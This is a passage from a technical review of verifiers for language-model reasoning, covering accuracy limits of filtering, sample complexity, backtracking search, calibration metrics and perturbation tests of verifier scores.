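| 10 | 83% |
| 100 | 45% |
| 1,000 | 0.03% |

Ten attempts usually include a correct answer and no persuasive wrong one, but 1,000 almost always include a persuasive wrong answer, which the verifier chooses. Dorner and colleagues proved that more attempts on a question can reduce accuracy in this way only if the ROC curve is not concave, meaning that its slope increases somewhere as F rises. They also proved that results from small numbers of attempts can't rule out this collapse. Even if the curve is concave, those results don't show whether accuracy will soon stop improving or eventually reach 100%.

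To apply these results, a user would need the ROC curve for each question, including its slope where the false positive rate is near zero. This slope is hard to measure because, in a sample of 1,000 wrong answers, a false positive rate of 0.1% corresponds to a single answer.

Dorner and colleagues tested the formulas by drawing 1,000 answers to each of a few school mathematics questions, and the predicted accuracies closely matched the simulated ones. But they used the same answers to estimate the ROC curves and to run the simulations, so the match mainly confirms the algebra. At least one of the curves was not entirely concave. They also judged correctness by the final answer, so the tests don't show the curves for verifiers that judge whether proofs are valid.

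The filtering limit may also apply to training. Dorner and colleagues considered reinforcement learning with an accept-or-reject reward and a KL penalty that keeps the generator near its original state. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the best possible generator behaves exactly like the original with its output filtered. In the example with the 15% ceiling, it would be wrong 85% of the time.

Rad and colleagues reach the more hopeful result that training can remove wrong solutions despite a noisy verifier. Their result depends on the verifier's errors being random, so that every wrong solution receives a lower average reward than a correct one. Dorner and colleagues' verifier always gives the same answer the same score, so a wrong answer that it accepts receives the full reward every time.

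### How many examples a verifier needs

In *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025) study whether training can produce a reliable verifier at all. They treat training as choosing from a fixed set of possible verifiers. They assume that one of these is perfect and that the training examples are random solutions with the first error marked.

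If there are *M* possible verifiers, then

(1/ε) × (ln M + ln(1/δ))

examples are enough to find one with an error rate of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. For a million possible verifiers, about 340 examples are enough for 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 5%. The reason is that a verifier with a higher error rate is very unlikely to judge all 340 examples correctly, so any verifier that does is probably a good one.

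This guarantee covers only new solutions from the same source as the training examples. If a generator is told that step 4 is wrong and replaces it, the revised solution comes from a different distribution. Balcan and colleagues therefore also studied a stronger requirement, that for most problems the verifier rejects *every* faulty solution, whatever its source.

A similar number of examples is enough for this if each problem has only a few correct solutions and the training data lists them all. Every departure from the list then serves as a negative example. This assumption is unrealistic for most mathematics, because a valid proof missing from the list also counts as wrong.

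If problems have many correct proofs and the training data contains only one of them per problem, chosen at random, the number of examples needed can grow in proportion to *M*, the number of possible verifiers. In the worst case, the possible proofs fall into a million groups, only one of which is faulty, and each possible verifier rejects a different group. Each correct proof then eliminates just one verifier. After 250,000 examples, any verifier that accepts at least half of the correct proofs still has at least a one-in-three chance of accepting faulty ones. EntailmentBank is this kind of dataset because it contains only correct proofs.

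Some sets of verifiers are much easier to learn. If the task is only to learn which of *n* inference rules are allowed, there are 2ⁿ possible verifiers, but the number of examples needed grows in proportion to *n*.

In a follow-up, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *Verify to Amplify*, removed the assumption that solutions come from a fixed source. Their verifier judges one solution at a time, in any order, and learns the location of the first error after each judgment. They bounded the total number of mistakes it makes, given a limit on how many of them can be wrong acceptances. For a million possible verifiers, their formula gives these bounds:

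| Wrong acceptances allowed | Maximum number of mistakes of either kind |
|---|---|
| None | 999,999 |
| 1 | 1,413 |
| 2 | 181 |
| No limit | 19 |

A verifier that must never accept a faulty proof has to reject any proof that even one candidate verifier not yet ruled out would reject, so it may learn extremely slowly. Allowing it to accept one or two faulty proofs removes most of that delay.

A verifier that checks each step can make a weak generator much stronger. A generator with a 20% chance of writing each next step correctly will complete a correct ten-step proof about once in ten million attempts. If a perfect verifier checks each step and allows up to 50 tries per step, the generator succeeds more than 99.9% of the time. For an imperfect verifier, Balcan and colleagues use a limit on its wrong acceptances to bound the chance of a wrong proof. Wrong rejections mostly lead the system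 to answer "I don't know."

This result requires "correct" to mean more than "valid". The generator must have a reasonable chance of correctly continuing any beginning the verifier accepts, so the verifier must also reject valid steps that make a correct continuation unlikely. A verifier that checks only whether steps are valid, like the one in NLProofS, doesn't meet this condition.

The verifier must also learn from situations that its own mistakes create. Balcan and colleagues constructed a generator that behaves normally until the verifier rejects a correct step, then proposes a hidden false one. Training data collected with a perfect verifier would never include this situation. LEAP applies the same principle by retraining on false proofs from its own search, but for only one round.

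Neither paper tests its theorems on trained verifiers, and their main assumption, that a perfect verifier is among the candidates, is doubtful for natural language. Even trained people disagree about which steps are valid, so no verifier can match all of their labels. The formulas also greatly overestimate how much data a neural network needs. A model with seven billion 16-bit parameters has so many possible settings that the first formula requires more than a trillion examples for a 5% error rate, while Zhang and colleagues used at most 860,000 in their comparison of labels. The theorems are so far more useful for showing which kinds of data and feedback matter than for predicting the accuracy of a particular verifier.

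### Search that can go back

Guided search also accumulates errors, because a search that only moves forward can't recover a path it has dropped. If each step has at least a 2% chance of losing every path that could still succeed, at least 45% of searches will fail within 30 steps. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) derives this kind of bound and argues that considering more candidates at each step may not help.

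Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, analysed search that can backtrack. Their ideal verifier gives the expected final reward if the generator continues from a partial solution. With a right-or-wrong reward, this is the chance of success that Math-Shepherd's soft labels estimate, so the ideal verifier measures utility rather than validity. The goal is to sample successful solutions with the same relative probabilities the generator gives them.

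With perfect scores, a forward-only search can sample from the correct distribution by choosing each step with probability proportional to the generator's probability times the verifier's score. Small errors in the scores can ruin the result. In one example, the generator writes the letters a, b and c at random, and the task is to avoid c, so correct samples should contain equal numbers of a's and b's on average. If the verifier scores every text ending in "a" 10% too high, about 52.4% of the letters will be a's. This bias is hard to notice in a short text, but in a correct sample of 10,000 letters, the share of a's is almost always between 49% and 51%.

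A verifier may also detect a mistake one step late. By then, a forward-only search has already committed to the bad step and cannot use the information.

Rohatgi and colleagues' algorithm, VGB, can remove its latest step. At each turn it stays where it is with probability one half. Otherwise, it moves to a neighbouring partial solution at random, using these weights:

- for each possible next step, the generator's probability times the verifier's score for the extended solution
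- for going back, the verifier's score for the current solution

Suppose the current solution scores 0.6 and there are two equally likely next steps. If both extended solutions also score 0.6, the forward weights add up to 0.6, and VGB is equally likely to go forward or back. If both score only 0.2, the forward weights add up to 0.2, and a move takes VGB back with probability 3/4. The low scores suggest that 0.6 was too high, and going back corrects for it.

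The main theorem assumes that every score for a partial solution is within a fixed factor of the true value, and that the final reward is known exactly. Under these assumptions, VGB gets as close as desired to the correct distribution for solutions of any length. The number of moves it needs grows roughly as the cube of the length, whereas generating complete attempts and rejecting the bad ones can take exponentially many samples.

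These conditions are hard for a verifier of natural-language proofs to meet. A partial proof that can't succeed must score exactly zero, because no positive score is within a fixed factor of zero. Knowing the final reward exactly requires knowing whether a finished proof is correct, which is the problem the verifier was supposed to solve.

A second theorem does not require the exact reward and limits only the verifier's average error over partial versions of good solutions. Its guarantee is weaker. VGB gives most good solutions a reasonable chance of appearing, but it may also produce many bad ones, so something else still has to choose between them. Rohatgi and colleagues also show that no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to succeed when the verifier is accurate only by one of several more familiar measures, such as the average absolute difference between estimated and true scores. A verifier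 with a low test error may therefore still be unsuitable for guiding a search.

They do not establish when ordinary training produces a verifier that meets their conditions. Their experiments used artificial letter sequences, balanced brackets, short Python tests and sentences without the letter "e". VGB generally matched the correct distribution better than forward-only sampling, but usually required more computation. On the Python task, it reduced the error in the distribution of test lengths by about a quarter but made little difference on the other two measures. None of the experiments involved proofs, where a verifier may keep giving high scores long after the argument has gone wrong, so its scores would not prompt the search to go back.

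## Calibration studies: whether scores match how often the reasoning is correct

A verifier is calibrated if its scores match frequencies, so that 80% of the deductions it scores at 0.8 are valid. If *S* is the score, and *Z* is 1 for a valid deduction and 0 for an invalid one, calibration means that

P(Z = 1 | S = s) = s

for every score *s* that the verifier gives. Researchers usually test this by grouping similar scores into bins. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) takes the gap between the average score and the share of valid deductions in each bin, then averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the bins. Here is the calculation for 20 invented deductions:

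| Score | Deductions | Valid | Share valid | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

ECE = (10/20 × 0.10) + (5/20 × 0.20) + (5/20 × 0.00) = 0.10

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome. A valid deduction scored at 0.9 adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the total, and an invalid one adds 0.81. The table's total is 3.90, which gives a Brier score of 0.195. Lower is better for both the Brier score and the ECE. Changing the top two scores to 0.8 and 0.4 would reduce the ECE to zero but the Brier score only to 0.18, because the scores still wouldn't separate valid from invalid deductions within each row.

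A verifier can have a perfect ECE without distinguishing valid deductions from invalid ones. Eleven of the 20 deductions are valid, so a verifier that scored every deduction 0.55 would have an ECE of zero. Its Brier score would be 0.248, worse than the original verifier's. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the same point, and *TCSAlgBench* (2026) has a likely example. In that benchmark, language models rated their confidence in their own proofs, and the ratings were compared with an external verifier's verdicts. Claude Opus 4.8 had a calibration error of about 2%, lower than any GPT model tested. But the verifier accepted only about 2% of its proofs, so the model could have achieved that low error by giving every proof a confidence near 2%.

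### A perfect ranking with wrong scores

Suppose a verifier scores every valid deduction at 0.95 and every invalid one at 0.90. Its AUROC is a perfect 1, but if half the deductions are valid, its ECE is 0.475, because it gives the invalid ones a 90% chance of being valid.

Training often doesn't require a verifier's scores to match how often the reasoning is correct. LEAP's contrastive loss, for example, fixes only the ratio of two scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that reward models trained on comparisons produce scores that rank answers but aren't probabilities. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* tested one such model, trained on 26 million preference pairs. Where the model predicted a 90% chance that an answer was correct, only 47% of answers were.

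Yang and colleagues call the scores in NLProofS "well-calibrated", but their evidence is about how useful the scores are and how well they rank goals. They cite ablations in which the search did worse without the verifier's score, and an AUROC of 0.91 for distinguishing provable from non-provable goals. For that test, they trained a linear classifier on the proof scores, which would work just as well if every score were halved. They report no calibration curve, ECE or Brier score, so we don't know whether steps scored at 0.9 are valid 90% of the time. NLProofS also averages the verifier's score with the generator's likelihood. That likelihood isn't a probability of validity, so the average would probably be miscalibrated even if the verifier's scores were perfectly calibrated.

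### Which event the score predicts

A score can only be calibrated for a particular event, and the average of a calibrated score equals the frequency of that event. Suppose that 90% of a set of deductions are valid, 15% entail the goal, and 60% belong to solutions that will end correctly. One score cannot be calibrated for all three events, because its average would have to be 0.90, 0.15 and 0.60.

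The chance that a solution will end correctly also depends on which model finishes it. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, define the *success probability* of a partial solution as the chance that a given language model will continue it to a correct answer. After the same valid first step, a strong model might succeed 60% of the time and a weak one 2%. A verifier that reads only the text gives the same score for both models, so its score must be wrong for at least one of them.

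Even the question of whether a step is valid may have no single right answer. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) deliberately leaves "deducible" without a formal definition, because a claim may follow immediately for a professional mathematician but not for a schoolchild. Similarly, the validity of the last step of the eagle proof depends on whether the reader takes a premise as a definition.

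If 70 out of 100 careful readers accept a step, a score of 0.7 is calibrated when the label comes from one reader chosen at random, but 0.3 too low when it comes from a majority vote, because all such steps are then labeled valid. With labels from random readers, no verifier can expect a Brier score below 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 on these steps. If a dataset has only one label per step, researchers can't distinguish this disagreement among readers from the verifier's own errors.

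### Process reward models overestimate success

Park and colleagues measured how well process reward models predict success probability. Their main verifier was the seven-billion-parameter model that Zhang and colleagues had trained on filtered labels. Six language models wrote solutions to MATH500, which contains 500 competition problems, and to 60 harder problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Park and colleagues estimated the true success probabilities using soft labels like Math-Shepherd's, based on eight continuations by the model that wrote the solution.

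The table shows the ECE of the verifier before and after Park and colleagues recalibrated it on 500 other problems from the same source as MATH500. The last column shows how often each model solved an AIME problem in a single attempt.

| Model writing the solutions | MATH500, before | MATH500, after | AIME, before | AIME, after | AIME solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.236 | 0.004 | 0.4% |
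| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.237 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 0.078 | 2.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.155 | 0.141 | 0.401 | 0.087 | 9.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.355 | 0.098 | 8.9% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.131 | 0.091 | 0.476 | 0.076 | 7.8% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.508 | 0.069 | 14.1% |

Most of the original errors were overestimates. For R1-Qwen-7B on AIME, overestimates made up 97% of the total squared error.

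Part of this overestimation arises because the verifier was tested on something different from what it was trained to predict. Zhang and colleagues' labels depended partly on whether a language model judged each step correct, and a solution can still fail after a correct step. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* tested the same verifier against human labels of step correctness and found an ECE of only 0.012 after an adjustment based on 100 labelled solutions. The problems differed from Park and colleagues', so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that the verifier's scores are easier to calibrate for step correctness than for a particular model's success.

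The repaired AIME figures are less impressive than they look, because a verifier that scored everything at zero would do about as well or better for five of the six models. Its ECE would equal the average success probability, which should be close to the share of problems solved. The repaired ECE is clearly lower only for R1-Qwen-7B, at 0.069 against about 0.14.

The repair was still useful for deciding how many solutions to sample. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the number needed for a chance *C* of at least one success is

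n = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p), rounded up

For a 99% chance, this gives 7 attempts when *p* is 0.5 and 44 when *p* is 0.1. The original scores overestimated the chance of success so much that the system stopped after about one attempt per problem on MATH500. Llama-3.2-1B then solved 23% of the problems, compared with 48% when the verifier always chose from 64 attempts. With repaired scores, it solved 46% using 64% as many attempts as the fixed 64 per problem. In every case, the system used the original scores to choose among the solutions, because choosing the best one only requires ranking them correctly.

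### Repairs and their limits

The simplest fix is to keep the scores and tune the acceptance threshold on held-out data, for example so that 95% of accepted steps are valid. But on harder problems, a larger share of the steps accepted at that threshold will be invalid, because more of the generated steps are wrong to begin with. Filtering works less well with a weaker generator for the same reason.

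*Temperature scaling* adjusts a verifier's scores by dividing its logit by a constant *T*, chosen on labelled data. With *T* = 2, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.81 and a score of 0.6 becomes 0.55. No positive *T* can move a score from one side of 0.5 to the other, so this method can't correct a score of 0.6 for solutions that succeed 10% of the time. That limit probably contributes to its poor results on AIME, where most attempts fail.

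Platt scaling avoids the problem by also adding a constant to the logit, and isotonic regression fits any function that never decreases. Both still give the same new score to items that had the same original score. If a verifier gives a score of 0.8 to solutions on easy problems, where 90% succeed, and on hard problems, where 20% succeed, no adjustment based only on the score can calibrate it for both groups.

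*Calibrated Decision Rewards* describes a verifier that FuturixAI built to judge final answers. The company calibrated the verifier's scores by fitting Platt scaling on 1,024 answers to mathematics problems of mixed difficulty. When it later used the verifier to train a model on problems the model mostly failed, the average score was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. On programming tasks, the expected calibration error was 0.142 with the scaling fitted on mathematics and 0.090 after refitting on 100 programming answers.

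Park and colleagues' repair, *quantile regression*, can treat two items with the same score differently because it fine-tunes the verifier itself. The new verifier outputs several estimates of the success probability, from cautious to optimistic. If *p* is the observed success rate and *r* is the estimate for quantile β, the loss is

β × max(0, p − r) + (1 − β) × max(0, r − p)

With β = 0.1, the loss is 0.18 for an estimate that is 0.2 too high and 0.02 for one that is 0.2 too low. Training therefore lowers the estimate until the true rate is above it about 90% of the time. The system used this conservative estimate to choose the number of attempts.

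This correction needs continuation labels, which are usually noisy and take a lot of compute to produce. The corrected scores also apply to only one language model, and the correction may need to be refitted for another.

A later study, *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026), found much larger errors when it tested the same verifier on partial solutions from Park and colleagues' dataset. Before recalibration, ECE on AIME was between 0.56 and 0.77, compared with 0.24 to 0.51 in the earlier study. The paper's version of quantile regression, which trained only a new output layer, lowered it to between 0.42 and 0.55. The paper's own method, which learns the whole distribution of success probabilities from the verifier's internal state, lowered it to between 0.09 and 0.42. Both studies found the verifier too optimistic, but the size of the error and the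 benefit of recalibration depend heavily on experimental details.

### Conformal filtering

*Conformal prediction* can limit errors without calibrated scores. Rubin-Toles and colleagues use it to remove doubtful claims from a solution. A language model splits the solution into claims and lists which claims depend on which. The method checks each claim against five other solutions to the same problem and assigns a lower risk score the more of them contain it. It then removes every claim whose score is above a threshold, along with any claim that depends on a removed one.

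To set the threshold, people label the claims in a set of calibration problems as correct or incorrect. Each problem's limit is the lowest threshold at which the filter lets an incorrect claim through. With 99 calibration problems and an allowed error rate of 10%, the threshold is set just below the tenth-lowest limit. The 99 limits divide the scale into 100 intervals, and a new problem's limit is equally likely to fall into any of them. Ten of these intervals are below the tenth-lowest limit, so the chance that the filter lets an incorrect claim through on a new problem is at most 10%.

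This argument assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that every ordering of the calibration problems and the new problem is equally likely. Problems drawn at random from a single source satisfy this assumption. It can fail if the problems get harder, the language model changes, or a search favours solutions with low risk scores.

Rubin-Toles and colleagues filtered solutions to competition problems so that 90% contained no errors, and kept close to 80% of the claims. A filter with a worse risk score would still meet the 90% guarantee, but it would have to remove more claims, possibly all of them.

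The guarantee is an average over problems, so the error rate can be far above 10% on hard ones. It also covers only whether the remaining claims follow from the problem, accepted knowledge and earlier claims, as judged by the annotators. An output can meet this standard without solving the problem. At the 10% setting, only 64% of the error-free outputs contained a correct final answer.

### Verifiers that write an analysis

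An obvious score for a generative verifier is the probability that the model assigns to its verdict after writing its analysis. *VERDI* (2026) found that this probability can be a very poor guide to whether the verdict is right. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, 95% of the wrong verdicts had a probability above 0.999. For three Qwen models, the AUROC for separating right verdicts from wrong ones was between 0.32 and 0.49, which is worse than chance.

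A likely reason is that the analysis has already determined the verdict before the model writes it. The verdict's probability then measures how well it agrees with the analysis, which may itself be wrong. Temperature scaling can't fix this because it leaves the order of the scores unchanged. *VERDI* instead estimates confidence from the written analysis, which raised the AUROC for the Qwen models to between 0.56 and 0.70. But 59% of the errors on FEVER came with an internally consistent analysis, so this method gave little warning of them.

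Other 2026 results are more encouraging. When DeepSeek-R1 checked medical claims in *Rethinking LLM Verification* (2026), its more confident verdicts were more often right, although its confidence didn't always match its accuracy. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) scores an answer by the fraction of its checked claims that pass. This score had an ECE of 0.093, compared with 0.139 for the confidence stated by the models that wrote the answers. On a held-out set, Platt scaling reduced the score's ECE from 0.111 to 0.060.

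The largest improvement was in *EviGen* (2026), where recalibrating a verifier of clinical reasoning cut its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.780 to 0.028. But the researchers had inserted the mistakes in that test, and real ones may be harder to recognise. Results from fact-checking, medicine and chemistry are also only weak evidence about verifiers of long mathematical proofs.

### Why selection undoes calibration

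A verifier with a low ECE can still badly overrate the solution it selects. Suppose every candidate has a true success probability of 0.5, and the verifier's scores have normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average score is correct, and the ECE is only about 0.08, but the highest score usually has a large positive error.

| Number of candidates | Average of the highest score | True success probability |
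|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.50 |

This effect is known as the *optimizer's curse* or *winner's curse*. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for candidates that really do differ:

overestimate = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores, h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and κ is the expected maximum of one standard normal draw per candidate, about 2.5 for 100 candidates. If the true values and the noise both have a standard deviation of 0.1, then h² is 0.5 and σ is about 0.14. On average, the top-scoring candidate of 100 has a score of about 0.85 and a true value of about 0.68. This candidate is still better than average, but much worse than its score suggests.

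Perfect calibration doesn't always prevent this, because it may hold only for a particular mix of problems. Suppose half the problems are easy and half are hard. On easy problems, 36 of every 100 attempts score 0.9, and 35 of those are correct. On hard problems, 4 of every 100 attempts score 0.9, and 1 of those is correct. With one attempt at each of 100 easy and 100 hard problems, 36 of the 40 answers that score 0.9 are correct, so the score is perfectly calibrated.

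If the system now makes 100 attempts at each problem and submits one that scores 0.9, it will find such an attempt for nearly every problem, including 98% of the hard ones. Hard problems then supply about half of the submitted answers instead of a tenth, and only about 61% of all submitted answers are correct. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) proves a more extreme result for choosing treatments. A model can pass tests of accuracy and calibration yet predict an excellent outcome for its chosen treatment when the real benefit is zero.

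Lowering uncertain scores before selecting a solution gives partial protection against lucky high scores. The verifier in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) learns to estimate the standard deviation of each of its scores and subtracts half of it. A step scored at 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.10 drops to 0.85, while one scored at 0.88 with a standard deviation of 0.03 drops only to 0.865 and now ranks higher. This helps only if the verifier gives the lucky score a high standard deviation. The adjusted scores aren't probabilities, so a user who needs to know how often the selected solutions are correct still has to label a sample of them, each chosen from the same number of candidates as in actual use.

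## Perturbation studies: which features of an argument move the score

A calibrated verifier might check each inference, or it might respond to features that happen to occur with valid arguments in the test data. In perturbation studies, researchers try to determine which by changing one property of an argument, keeping the rest fixed, and checking whether the score tracks the argument's validity.

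The table shows three such changes to the first step of the eagle proof: "Eagles eat rabbits. Rabbits are animals. So eagles eat animals."

| Change | New version | Still valid? | The score should |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a familiar word | Eagles eat wumpuses. Wumpuses are animals. So eagles eat animals. | Yes | stay the same |
| Add an irrelevant premise | Eagles eat rabbits. Rabbits are animals. Rabbits eat plants. So eagles eat animals. | Yes | stay the same |
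| Reverse the conclusion | Eagles eat rabbits. Rabbits are animals. So animals eat eagles. | No | fall |

If the score drops after either of the first two changes, or stays high after the third, the verifier relies on something other than validity. The test doesn't measure how often this causes mistakes. If a verifier accepts every reversed conclusion, but only one argument in a thousand contains one, it will make this mistake at most once per thousand arguments in ordinary use. The risk grows if a search or a training run makes reversed conclusions more common.

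Changing only one property is also difficult. Replacing "rabbits" with "wumpuses" prevents the verifier from using known facts about rabbits, but it also makes the sentence less like the training data, and either difference could lower the score.

### Word overlap

Zhao and colleagues warned that LEAP's verifier might mistake shared words for entailment. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, had already built a test for this weakness, called HANS. It targets three shortcuts that give the right answer on many ordinary examples but not on pairs like these:

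| Shortcut: accept the hypothesis if | Premise | Hypothesis that doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|
| all its words appear in the premise | The eagle chased the heron. | The heron chased the eagle. |
| its words form an unbroken string in the premise | The heron near the eagle slept. | The eagle slept. |
| it is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the eagle slept, the heron escaped. | The eagle slept. |

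Models trained on MNLI, including BERT, one of the best text models of the time, did very poorly on HANS. LEAP's original verifier also learned entailment from MNLI, although its base model, DeBERTa, is newer and stronger than BERT.

The evidence on more recent models is less direct. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models judged entailment between metaphorical sentences more accurately when the premise and hypothesis shared more words. But accuracy was also higher for shorter sentences, and the study compared existing datasets instead of editing the sentences, so it can't isolate the effect of shared words.

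### Cues in the goal alone

A more drastic test removes the premise. If the three NLI labels are equally common, a classifier that reads only the hypothesis should be right about a third of the time. Gururangan et al. (2018) and Poliak et al. (2018) showed that such classifiers do much better on MNLI and the older SNLI dataset. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, explain that negation and other function words are strong signs of contradiction in these datasets. An annotator who needs a sentence that contradicts "The committee approved the plan" can write "The committee never approved the plan."

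Text written by language models can contain the same cues. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), a BERT classifier trained only on SNLI's hypotheses was 72% accurate on SNLI and 88% accurate on examples written by GPT-4. Even a simple method based on individual words scored 64% and 82%. A verifier trained on model-written mistakes, as LEAP's is, could learn such cues.

Careful dataset construction can make such cues harder to use. *SEA-NLI* (2026) tested two versions of Google's Gemma model on a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, with and without the premise. Removing the premise lowered their F1 scores from 77–88 to 21–29, below the 33 expected from guessing. A classifier trained on the dataset's hypotheses would be a stricter test, because it could learn cues that a general model hasn't been trained to use.

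Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested current models by deleting every noun. The committee example becomes "The approved the" and "The never approved the." Nobody could say what these sentences are about, but "never" still suggests a contradiction. To compare models with different starting accuracies, they calculated the share of above-chance performance that each model kept:

share kept = (accuracy after − chance) / (accuracy before − chance)

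For example, RoBERTa scored 87.8% on normal MNLI text and about 73% with the nouns removed, keeping 72% of its advantage over chance. The table compares MNLI with ANLI, which has fewer cues because its annotators tried to write examples that would fool strong models.

| Model | Share kept on MNLI | Share kept on ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (a larger version for ANLI) | 72% | 24% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70% | 19% |
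| Qwen3.8-27B | 63% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 25% |
| Grok 4.7 | 43% | 38% |

The large language models therefore show the same pattern as RoBERTa, which dates from 2019. Only Grok 4.7, the one model that reasoned before answering, kept similar shares on both datasets. Reasoning could reduce the reliance on cues, but the result comes from one model and 400 examples per dataset.

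The models might instead have memorised MNLI during training. To rule this out, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis created 368 new examples from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. After the nouns were deleted, all eight language models kept more of their performance on examples in MNLI's style than on examples written to avoid its cues. Deleting the function words instead reversed this advantage, as expected if those words carry the cues.

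DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of the study's MNLI examples when their nouns were removed. Its raw accuracy implied that it had kept only 22% of its performance, but the figure was 49% after the researchers corrected for its general preference for that answer. A perturbation can shift all of a verifier's scores at once, and researchers who use a fixed acceptance threshold may mistake this shift for a loss of information.

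The cues behind these shortcuts can be real evidence within a dataset. If most of its sentences with "never" are contradictions, a verifier that uses the word will be more accurate on that dataset. But the cues depend on the habits of the people or models who wrote the text. Most models in the table kept at least twice as much of their performance on MNLI as on ANLI, so a verifier's accuracy on one source may be a poor guide to its accuracy on another.

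Models also did well without nouns on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions without such cues in the hypothesis, because they could answer many of the questions from background knowledge. That knowledge is better evidence than the cues of whether a claim is true, but a verifier has to decide whether the argument supports the claim.

### Believable conclusions

*Belief bias* is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Here are two arguments of the same form:

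- All birds need water. All herons need water. So all herons are birds.
- All birds need water. All roses need water. So all roses are birds.

Both are invalid, for much the same reason that line 7 of the eagle proof is invalid under strict logic. A verifier with belief bias would give the first a higher score.

*Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 language models on 160 arguments like these. Twelve models were more accurate when logic and belief agreed than when they conflicted. The gap averaged 10.8 percentage points across models. It was under 2 points for the best models and as large as 46.9 points among the weaker ones.

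Those large gaps may come from the different shares of invalid arguments in the two groups rather than from belief bias. The paper's totals imply that 64 of the 82 arguments in the "agree" group are invalid, compared with 20 of the 78 in the "conflict" group. A model that called every argument invalid would be right 78% of the time in the first group and 26% in the second, a gap of 52 points. A fairer test would use only invalid arguments and compare how often a model accepts those with believable conclusions and those with unbelievable ones.

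The best models' small gaps are more reassuring, because a strong preference for either verdict would usually have produced larger gaps. They support the view that this perturbation has less effect on stronger models, at least in arguments with only two premises.

*BIS Reasoning 1.0* (2025), a Japanese dataset, focuses on valid arguments whose conclusions conflict with common beliefs. It can show whether a model wrongly rejects such arguments, but a verifier that accepted every argument would score well on it. LEAP's main tests couldn't isolate belief bias, because the provable and non-provable goals were all answers to science questions and probably about equally believable.

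### Removing or swapping the question

Verifiers for long mathematical solutions usually read the question along with the solution, so researchers can test them by removing the question. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) had language models write several solutions to each problem and a verifier choose one. In some runs, they removed the question from the verifier's input or replaced it with a different question. The table shows the average percentage of problems solved on four sets of mathematics problems when the verifier chose from eight solutions.

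| Verifier | Single attempt, no verifier | With the question | Question removed | Question swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, scoring whole solutions | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama, scoring steps | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |
| Skywork 7B, scoring steps | 64.4 | 66.7 | 65.8 | 64.4 |

Without the question, the Llama verifiers still gave roughly three-quarters of their usual benefit. The Skywork verifier gave little benefit even with the question, so its results are harder to interpret. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent, and that they depend little on understanding the problem.

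An alternative explanation is that removing the question often removes little information. Suppose the question is "A farmer plants 12 rows of 8 trees. How many trees are there?" and a solution begins "12 rows of 8 trees make 12 × 8 = 86 trees." The solution repeats the facts, so the arithmetic error is visible without the question. Even a verifier that understood the problem perfectly could therefore still choose well among such solutions when the question is removed.

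The swapped questions are evidence against the strongest version of the claim. If the new question is about train times, every solution about trees is wrong, so a verifier that reads the question has no good basis for ranking one above another, and its choices should be about as good as random ones. The Llama verifiers did slightly worse than a single attempt, so they were using the original question when they had it, although the mismatched text may also have disrupted their scoring in less sensible ways.

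The most worrying case is a coherent solution to a misread question, such as one that correctly multiplies 15 rows by 8 when the farmer planted 12 rows. Xu and colleagues came close to testing this by changing the numbers in the questions. On grade-school problems, changing the numbers moved a small Skywork verifier's scores more than removing or swapping the question did. But they measured only the size of the change, so we don't know whether the scores fell, as they should have.

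### Planted errors

*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) changes the solution instead of the question, using GPT-4o to rewrite correct solutions from PRM800K so that they contain particular kinds of fault. The benchmark has 6,216 problems, including a small set of alternative correct solutions. Five volunteers checked a tenth of the data and judged more than 92% of the changes correct, so as many as 8% of the planted faults may have the wrong label.

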